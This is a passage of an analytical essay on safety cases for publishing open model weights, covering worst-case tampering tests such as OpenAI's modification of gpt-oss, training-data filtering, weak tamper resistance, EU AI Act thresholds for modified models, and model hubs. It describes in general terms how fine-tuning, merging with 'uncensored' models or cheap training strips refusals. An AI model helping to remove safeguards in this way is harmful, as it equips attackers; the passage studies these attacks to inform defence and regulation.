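B can catch a change this large by sending the service a fresh random sample of 200 ordinary questions each day and raising an alarm if M refuses seven or more. At the old refusal rate, B would get fewer than two false alarms a year. At the new rate, the alarm would go off on the first day about 95% of the time. A smaller change would take longer to detect. Software can count refusals, but B would need a pharmacist to check the doses.

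B could instead pay A to keep the old version running under a fixed name. B's tests would remain valid, but its customers would still be exposed to the dosing flaw. A reasonable compromise is for A to announce each update, describe what it changes and run both versions side by side for a few weeks, so that B can test the new one before switching. An urgent fix can't wait that long, so A could put it in a filter first, leave the weights alone and tell B the same day. B should accept the filter untested, because refusing a pharmacist's question does less harm than an overdose.

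If a developer fine-tunes a model for a customer and runs the result on the developer's servers, updating the original model doesn't fix the customer's version. But the developer may still have the customer's training data, so it could fine-tune the updated model on the same data and offer the customer the result to test. The developer couldn't do this if the customer had downloaded the weights and kept its data to itself.

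A silent fix also leaves people who use the published weights uninformed. Their copies have the same flaw as the old hosted version, and an announcement from A might have been their only warning. An attacker can compare the repaired service's answers with those of a downloaded copy and work out what A changed. When A fixes its service, it should therefore tell the people who run M themselves which versions have the flaw and what they can do about it, even if it can't make them act.

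## Safety arguments for published weights whose derivatives cannot be seen

After Developer A publishes M's weights, people can modify M without telling A and ignore any fix that A releases later. A can't test most of the derivatives because it will never see them, and licence terms won't restrain the people A worries about most. A's safety case for publishing the weights therefore has to cover every derivative that someone could make from M.

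### A claim about every reachable derivative

Let b be a budget of skill, data and computing power, and let Reach(M, b) be the set of models that someone with that budget could make from M, including M itself. S stands for the tools that people already have. R(S) is the risk of one kind of harm when people have those tools, for example the expected number of deaths a year from biological attacks. If θ is the largest increase in risk that A considers acceptable, A has to show that

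R(S + d) − R(S) ≤ θ for every d in Reach(M, b)

The worst case, W, is the largest value of R(S + d) − R(S) over all reachable derivatives, so the claim is that W ≤ θ.

The claim means little until A specifies the attacker's skills and resources, because it may hold against a student with a gaming computer but fail against a company with a hundred engineers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

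A also has to allow for attackers who use other people's work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. An ordinary user can't retrain a very large model but can download one that a professional team has retrained and published. A should therefore use the professional team's budget to judge which derivatives are possible, even if the attacker it has in mind is an ordinary user.

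The same budget also buys more computing each year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% annually. At that rate, a modification that needs $1 million of computing today would need about $340,000 in three years, and people will still have the weights.

This kind of claim works only for harms that require a scarce ability. Anyone with modest skills can train M to recommend wrong doses, so A could never show that every derivative gives safe advice about medicines. Company B has to support that claim for its own product.

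### Why tests give only a lower bound

A can make some dangerous derivatives itself and test them. If the worst of them adds L to the risk, then W is at least L. If L is above θ, the claim is false. If L is below θ, the claim may still be false, because someone else may find a more effective way to modify M. Suppose A measures danger by the score on a test and sets the limit at 60%. It makes 20 modified versions, and the highest score is 48%. A then knows that the worst case is at least 48%, but not whether it exceeds 60%.

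Testing B's filter on a larger random sample of harmful answers and calculating a confidence limit doesn't solve this, because attackers try many changes to a model and keep the one that works best, rather than modifying it at random. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

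To get an upper bound, A has to add a margin, m, for how much better an attacker with budget b could do than A's own testers:

L ≤ W ≤ L + m

The claim holds if L + m ≤ θ. The tests supply L, but A has to argue for its value of m. It could show that its testers had more skill and money than the attacker, that several different methods gave similar results, or that further training had stopped helping. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary tests. Simulated tampering by itself gives a higher lower bound, which A can turn into an upper bound only by defending a value of m.

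A could argue that no reachable derivative has the dangerous ability, that comparable models have already created most of the risk, or that M's safeguards put dangerous derivatives beyond the attacker's budget. Developers and researchers have tried all three.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

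OpenAI researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost no unsafe requests. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden text. The final test used harder, professional-level challenges that the model hadn't been trained on.

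The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model at this threshold could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is rarely written down | One point above o3 |
| OpenAI's other biology tests | Below o3 |
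| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Below human experts |
| Outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly above the original gpt-oss, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

The released gpt-oss scored about 0% on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After modification, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the released version would have measured its refusals and shown almost nothing about its knowledge.

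Wallace and colleagues also provide some evidence that m was small. In cybersecurity, none of the other techniques they tried added more than four percentage points. Most of the model's failures were lapses in general skills, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in those skills. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model hadn't reached the High threshold in either field.

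This is fairly strong evidence for August 2025, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. However, the specialist training sets were small, the model had only simple tools, and most of the tests measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3. There was little room for error, because less than three weeks earlier OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology and chemistry.

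A low score is more convincing when the model fails even easy versions of a task. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends starting with simple tests that need few resources, because a model that clearly fails them is unlikely to succeed at the real task. The 0% score on simulated networks is evidence of this kind. But developers can make this argument less often as models improve. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It also warned that ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be difficult or impossible.

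A more recent Chinese model shows how large m can be. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to the GLM-5.3 model card, both use the same base model, and every improvement came from later training. The score on ExploitBench, a test of turning security flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.AI had more resources than most attackers, and outsiders would have had to start from the finished GLM-5.2. Even so, a safety case for GLM-5.2 that covered an attacker as capable as Z.AI would have needed a margin of at least 30 points on this test. Z.AI writes that the model's cyber ability developed faster than the company expected.

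In their March 2026 review of open technical problems, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. Most developers had therefore not published even a lower bound.

### Marginal risk and the gap between open and closed models

The difference R(S + d) − R(S) is the marginal risk of publishing M. If people can already download something equally dangerous, M adds little. OpenAI also made this argument about gpt-oss. On most of its biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, but on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work, gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They modified only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what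 attackers could do with the other models.

A developer that compares its model with closed ones needs to know how far behind the open models are. For cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October. Its index of general ability shows a smaller gap, averaging four months since January 2026. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), gives a range of three to twelve months depending on the capability.

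Publishing a model's weights can add significant risk even when its capabilities are only slightly behind those of closed models, because a closed model's host keeps control of access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks but refused none of the risky ones. If M is the first open-weight model to match a monitored closed one, attackers gain unmonitored access to that level of capability. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

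A comparison of test scores alone would miss the risk added by an open model's lower price. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models got about equally far. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

The marginal-risk argument also allows danger to build up in small steps. Suppose every developer accepts an increase of up to 2 units of risk, and each new model adds 1. All the releases pass, but after ten of them the risk has risen by 10 units, because each developer includes its predecessors' models in S. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. A could add a second condition:

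R(S + d) ≤ C

Here C is a fixed ceiling that doesn't rise when someone else publishes a model. If other developers have already pushed the risk above C, A can't meet this condition even with a model that adds no risk. Withholding M would then do little good, and money spent on defences would probably do more.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. No common standard prevents this, so the least cautious developer can raise the baseline that everyone else uses.

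### Training data that leaves out dangerous knowledge

Tamper resistance is how much deliberate modification a safeguard can survive. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving the underlying knowledge intact, but a model that never learned the material would have to be taught it, which should take more data and computing.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, 8.42% of those in the main training stage. A gentler version had a second program re-examine the flagged documents in the final stage and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

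The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology and showed no apparent loss on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best later-stage safeguards. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly disabled the later-stage safeguards, so someone modifying a model could easily remove those safeguards by accident.

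The result supports a safety claim only against attackers with a small budget. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $136 if each processor costs $4 an hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend at least 7,000 times as much. Casper and colleagues also note that nobody knows whether obtaining suitable training data would hinder an attacker.

Filtering doesn't help if the attacker supplies the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a later-stage method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this in unmodified models. No combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right text may not need the model much, but an attacker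 who doesn't understand the text might still need the model to explain it.

Training models on false information about biological threats didn't improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat-related tests.

Other attempts at filtering have been less successful. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect. The result may differ from that of *Deep Ignorance* because half of the material remained, but the two studies differ in many other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity, or for very narrow topics. Hacking skills may be especially hard to filter out because defenders and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge.

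### Limits of later-stage safeguards

Many researchers have tried to add tamper resistance after the main training, for example by making a model "unlearn" a subject. Designers of these methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers tested them. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

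The designers' figures are too high for the same reason that a developer's own tests underestimate the worst case. A designer can show that a safeguard survives certain attacks, but someone else may find a quicker one. In its safety case, A should therefore credit a safeguard only with the resistance that independent testers have measured, and still keep a margin. Bengio and colleagues call the filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, but this is a modest claim because the other safeguards perform poorly.

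### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. Z.AI supports stricter thresholds for open weights even though it would benefit commercially from lenient rules.

The framework adapts an earlier one for frontier models in general, in which many measures rely on the developer controlling access. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release by considering together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing weights increases the risk from the first two because anyone can run the model anywhere, without supervision. An open-weight model should therefore count as too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

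Tse and colleagues don't specify how much lower the threshold should be. They also want developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by retraining them. That measurement already covers much of the effect of modification, so a developer that also applies a lower threshold designed for the model as released could count that effect twice. The developer would still need to lower the threshold somewhat to account for the lack of monitoring.

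The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after malicious modification | Full publication of the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting platforms | Staged or restricted access, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates publication |
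| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example on biological threats | The developer suspends or postpones release |

The green condition is close to the claim that W ≤ θ, because it covers modified versions. If a developer moves a model to the red zone after publishing it, the only measures left are those the rest of society can take, such as strengthening defences.

The framework also recommends new tests of the affected parts whenever the training data, later training, architecture, tools, agent abilities or form of release changes materially. This would have covered the change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, even though the base model was the same. It would also apply when A releases a hosted model's weights without changing them. But the framework can't make an unknown modifier run these tests.

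Tse and colleagues suggest indirect monitoring for derivatives that the developer can't see. A could look for patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, test derivatives on public hubs and share warnings with other developers. They accept that this doesn't give A a full view. The GLM-5.3 page on Hugging Face lists 3 fine-tuned versions, 37 quantized versions and 410,074 downloads in a month. Many of those downloads probably came from automated systems or repeat users, and few people can retrain a model with 753 billion parameters. But someone who has built an attack tool has little reason to list it, so while derivatives found on public hubs can raise A's lower bound, finding no dangerous ones is weak evidence that none exist.

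Tse and colleagues also suggest lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. Lighter checks are reasonable only while the closed frontier isn't very dangerous. AISI reports that two closed models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. A model well below these two could still be more dangerous than any earlier open-weight model.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

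Z.AI had already tried a staged release. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese lab had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

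The delay gave defenders a short head start. Z.AI reported that its GLM models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, far more than volunteers could be expected to repair in two weeks. The delay also gave the company time to discover problems before they became permanent. But vetted partners don't behave like attackers, so their experience is weak evidence about the worst derivative an attacker could make. Z.AI acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after publication.

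Under the framework, a yellow-zone model needs safeguards, but these disappear when its weights become public. Two weeks of restricted access alone can't move such a model to the green zone. The developer needs evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable without those safeguards. The model card gives scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety evaluation, so readers can't judge whether Z.AI had such evidence.

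In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This shows that the published model has an ability that would be valuable to criminals, but not that criminals have done the same or that they couldn't have used another model.

### Objections to restricting weights

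Advocates of open weights argue that a safety case like this ignores the benefits. According to AISI, users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings. Defenders benefit too. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after the guardrails on American models blocked its requests.

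A should consider these benefits when deciding whether to publish, but most of them don't reduce the risk of a biological attack. Better defences are an exception. If publishing M helps defenders prevent attacks, A can subtract the harm they prevent from R(S + d). A would need evidence that defenders will act quickly enough, not just that they could use the model.

Gomes argues that restrictions may move risk elsewhere. Few countries have the hardware to train advanced models, so for many, open weights offer the best chance of controlling their own AI. Without open weights, users may turn to foreign services or unsupervised tools. This is a good reason to offer alternatives such as subsidised, monitored access. The argument is weaker for severe misuse, because Gomes's evidence concerns smuggled chips and employees who use forbidden chatbots, not people planning attacks.

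Hosted models can be vulnerable too. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers undermined a hosted model's safety training through its own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. A safety case for a hosted model therefore has to cover the derivatives that customers can make on the service. But the host can still intervene, whereas A has to assume that an attacker with published weights can keep trying in private for as long as it takes.

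The strongest reason for caution is that, as Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can publish a closed model later but can't recall one it has published. Waiting also tends to lower M's marginal risk, because other developers may publish comparable models first. A loses some of the benefits while it waits, and if every cautious developer waits, the least cautious one will decide when the ability becomes public. But A can correct an unnecessary delay by publishing M, while a mistaken publication leaves dangerous copies in use for years. A should therefore choose a budget that allows for cheaper computing and better methods in later years, since attackers will have both.

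## Derivatives that no developer, contract or law covers

Worst-case arguments for publishing M don't cover ordinary failures, such as wrong doses, so someone further down the chain has to deal with them. Company B has a product, paying customers and good reason to test, but hobbyist C and many of the other people who upload modified models have none of these.

### How far models spread

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* arranges 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees, using the links that uploaders declare. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 language model and contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, 13 of them quantized and 5 fine-tuned. The remaining 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tuned children, so a flaw introduced in either one could reach much of the family.

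The number of derivatives that declare a parent is harder to measure. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a dataset with about 3.02 million links between parents and children, more than one for every model on the hub. But a merged model can have several parents, and the hub's metadata may record the same link twice, so the number of links doesn't show how many models declare a parent. About a third of the models have no model card, where an uploader would normally name the parent, so at most about two-thirds of all models can have declared one there. Nobody can calculate the share among derivatives alone, because a derivative with no declared parent looks like a model trained from scratch.

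Downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week made up about 0.15% of those on the hub but received 49.6% of all downloads. Derivatives also cluster around popular bases. Hugging Face counts 113,000 Qwen derivatives, equivalent to about one in twenty of its public models.

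The people who publish popular model files often didn't train the models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the most downloaded account was lmstudio-community, which publishes compressed versions of other developers' models. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries between base model creators and users. Someone who chooses a well-known model may therefore run a file that the model's developer never tested.

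### How responsibility thins along a chain

Suppose a volunteer compresses C's merged model to 4 bits, and a charity uses the compressed file to answer questions from people who care for elderly relatives. A tested M, and B tested its own product with a filter in place. C assumed that a company like B must have tested its weights. The volunteer only rounded the weights and considered safety C's job. The charity saw a popular model with A's and B's names in its history. Each assumption is understandable, but nobody has tested the file that the charity runs.

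Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that attribution and accountability "thin out at every step" as people modify and re-upload a model. They also argue that the gap between the tested model and the deployed one widens with each generation. Safety does not always decline this way, since some changes strengthen refusals. The argument is more convincing when applied to what makers know, because each new maker usually knows less about how the earlier models were trained and tested.

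*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes the underlying problem. Williams and colleagues cite it for the idea of "distributed responsibility", which arises because upstream and downstream developers control different aspects of a model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) extends this work to the software around the model. It describes a "stakeholder cascade", in which several parties each influence part of a system's behaviour and usually see only the part they manage, and a "component cascade", in which the effects of connected components build on each other.

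In one example, a company provides a mental health chatbot for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis. The system then sends a crisis plan to an open-weight model, which writes a suitable reply. Someone files a formal report, and a passing remark becomes a high-priority workplace case. An auditor who tested only the language model would find that it responded well to the crisis described in its input, but would not see how the remark came to be classified as a crisis.

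Testing the complete chatbot would reveal the bad outcome but not necessarily which component caused it or who should fix it. Open weights help only a little, because the database and the outside service can remain closed. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly as components are added, and the eleven components in the external reviewers' diagram of a Google DeepMind deployment already form 55 pairs. Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine such interactions, but they offer research directions rather than a method a charity could use now.

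### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act recognises that people can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider, with a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

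Suppose A trained M with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is then a third of that, or 10²⁴ operations. If B fine-tunes M with 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the threshold, B doesn't become a provider of the modified model.

The guidelines include a standard approximation for the computing needed to train many language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. If M has 70 billion parameters, B's 10²¹ operations correspond to about 2.4 billion tokens. B would have to train M on about 2.4 trillion tokens to reach the line.

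If B can't find out or estimate how much computing A used, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and for other general-purpose models about 3.3 × 10²². The Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, so M would normally fall into the lower category. Oddly, if A keeps its figure secret and B can't estimate it, B's threshold is 30 times lower than if A had published the figure.

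A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. It must document what it changed, inform integrators about the change, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

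The rule applies only to parties other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the original provider's later training never creates a new model, however much computing it uses. If B fine-tunes M on A's servers, it may be unclear whether A or B modified the model. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor, and A normally has that control in a hosted service.

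### Why the line is so high

The European Commission (2025) expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly and to involve enough data for the copyright duties to matter. It also believes the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect systemic risk. It chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model, so people who modify larger models would cross a fixed threshold more easily.

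The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that most developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. The Commission accepts that few modifiers may cross the threshold today and expects the number to grow. An earlier draft was much stricter, setting the threshold at about 3 × 10²¹ operations for every model, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. B would have reached a third of that threshold.

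These are good reasons to exempt most modifiers from the paperwork, but the amount of computing measures the modifier's effort rather than the change in the model's safety. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. At $4 an hour, $200 pays for 50 hours on one H100 processor, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations if the processor runs at half its peak speed.

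| Change to M | Operations | Share of the line | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's fine-tuning on medicines | 10²¹ | 0.1% | Unknown until B tests it |
| Deliberate removal of refusals | About 9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.009% | Most could disappear |
| Merging with an "uncensored" model | Almost none | About 0% | Often a large loss |
| Rounding to 4 bits | Almost none | About 0% | Possibly some loss |
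| Training on 2.4 trillion more tokens | 10²⁴ | 100% | Could be large or small |

The amount of computing used in training is also a rough guide to capabilities. Williams and colleagues cite research on inexpensive ways to improve a finished model. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

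The Commission could have based the rule on changes in a model's behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research service, describes how to compare the original and modified models by their capabilities, by their answers to individual questions, or by indirect measures such as computing and the amount of data. Comparing answers would detect lost refusals if the questions included harmful requests. But every modifier would have to run the comparison to find out whether the law applied, whereas modifiers can often estimate computing from their records. A reasonable compromise would keep the computing threshold and separately cover anyone who deliberately removes safeguards.

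Company D's distilled model differs because D trains its own weights. Training a phone model with 2 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, for example, would take about 2.4 × 10²² operations, below the 10²³ at which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. Computing used to generate private training data can count towards the threshold for systemic risk, but the computing that trained the teacher doesn't. D could therefore copy much of what M can do without inheriting any of M's position under the Act.

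### What integrators are entitled to know

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that intend to build those models into AI systems, and to keep it up to date. According to the European Commission, this information includes the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and formats, instructions for integrating it, and the type, origin and preparation of its data. The information should help integrators understand what the model can and can't do.

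This would tell B a good deal about M, but the list doesn't include the results of safety tests. Those belong in separate documentation that the provider gives to the authorities on request. B could learn that M accepts images without learning which attacks nearly succeeded against it. C may not be entitled even to the basic information, because it publishes models and doesn't build systems.

Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty, although their providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A licence qualifies only if its sole restrictions on using the model are rules on attribution and on passing on the same terms. If A publishes M under the MIT licence, it may therefore owe integrators no documentation. Adding a ban on weapons development to the licence would end the exemption, so integrators would be entitled to more information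 about M.

An integrator that doesn't get the required information can complain to the EU's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

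B may also have duties for its finished product, even though its fine-tuning is too small to make B a model provider. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). They could cover the pharmacy assistant if it counts as a medical device. C's upload has no stated medical purpose, so they probably wouldn't cover it.

### California and New York

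California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, but the developer itself must have used, or plan to use, that much computing. B's fine-tuning used a hundred-thousandth of that amount, and M is also far below it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. That clause would not have covered D, because D's teacher wasn't a frontier model. New York later agreed to amendments that brought the law closer to California's, so distillers can't rely on the 2025 wording.

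### Three ways to regulate modifications

Williams and colleagues compare three policies: duties for modifiers, duties for upstream developers, and voluntary guidance combined with ordinary liability law.

Legal duties for those who modify models would let a regulator act directly against a dangerous derivative. Well-meaning companies would know what the law requires of them, and even simple registration would help regulators learn who modifies which models. But the regulator would have to oversee a great many companies and individuals. Small firms would bear the highest costs relative to their size, some people would ignore the rules, and many would know too little about the original model to find the risks. Verified cases of harm from modified models are also scarce, although this may be because nobody checks whether a harmful system used one.

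Upstream developers are fewer than modifiers and usually have more money and expertise. Legislation could require A to screen its fine-tuning customers, restrict risky changes, leave a margin in its safety case and warn modifiers about dangerous changes. Many developers already do some of this. But most of these controls fail once the weights are public, and the regulator might still have no power over the person who made a harmful change. A might also forbid useful modifications or monitor customers excessively to protect itself. For open weights, the most useful upstream duty is probably worst-case testing before release.

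Guidance needs no new legislation and lets governments test a requirement before making it compulsory. B could also use it to press A for information. Liability law applies only after harm occurs, but it can cover risks nobody foresaw. The main problems are that careless modifiers can ignore guidance and that a patient would struggle to prove C's merge caused an injury. Suing a hobbyist may also recover very little.

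Williams and colleagues recommend including downstream risks in any regulation of upstream developers, issuing guidance now, and monitoring whether modifiers need duties of their own. They also sketch a narrow rule for modifiers. It would apply only if the law already regulates the original model and the modifier either knowingly weakened its safeguards or had other reasons to believe the risk might have become unacceptable. The modifier would have to register and either show that the risk remains acceptable, for instance because the change doesn't materially affect the original safety case, or take measures to reduce it.

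This would give inherited claims a legal role, somewhat like the EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule. It could work for B if A shared its safety case and had written clear limits into it. It would also catch someone who deliberately removes a regulated model's refusals. But it would often miss accidental damage, which is common after fine-tuning, because B may have no reason to believe anything is wrong if it never tests the tuned model. A modifier that sells its model should therefore have to run a short standard test, using prompts from the upstream developer, and publish the result.

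### What model hubs could do

Almost every public derivative passes through a hub, so a hub can reach people unknown to A and the regulators. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer who uploads a model, not the hub, is its provider. Williams and colleagues leave open whether hubs should be regulated too. Hugging Face already records declared parents, displays security warnings and occasionally removes models, so it could do more with its existing tools.

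The easiest improvement would be to require every uploader to name the parent models or choose "trained from scratch" or "unknown". This takes seconds and would let hubs count undeclared parents. Some people would lie, and checking their answers is still difficult. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tests its method on five trees of seven or nine models each, all fine-tuned from known Llama and Qwen models. The Granite tree is at least 16 times as large and contains many quantized versions. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* uses pairs of sibling models in place of grandparents and grandchildren, so it gives only indirect evidence about longer chains. For now, a hub could use such methods to select suspicious uploads for review, but it shouldn't remove a model on that evidence alone.

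Hubs could also label derivatives that have no safety results for the exact file. In the samples described earlier, fewer than one in ten derivatives had any safety documentation, so the label would appear on almost every page and people would soon stop noticing it. A download warning would probably work better, or a search filter that hides untested models by default.

A hub could test the most popular models itself. Over 265 weeks, 2,875 models appeared in the weekly top 200, so after the first week only about ten new ones entered the list each week. That is few enough for a hub to run a basic refusal test on each new language model. This would protect many ordinary users, including the charity if its file were popular enough. It would do little to stop an attacker, who needs only one obscure model and may prefer one without refusals.

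Removal is the strongest measure, but current practice generally allows even models whose makers openly removed the refusals. Deleting all such models would be excessive, since researchers use them and a small storytelling model without refusals may add almost no danger. A better rule would consider both the missing safeguards and what the model can do, and would apply first to capable models that help with severe harms. The hub could block identical copies by their hash, but this would miss copies with even a tiny change. The hub would also need to review the removed model's declared descendants, because they may have the same dangerous abilities under other names.
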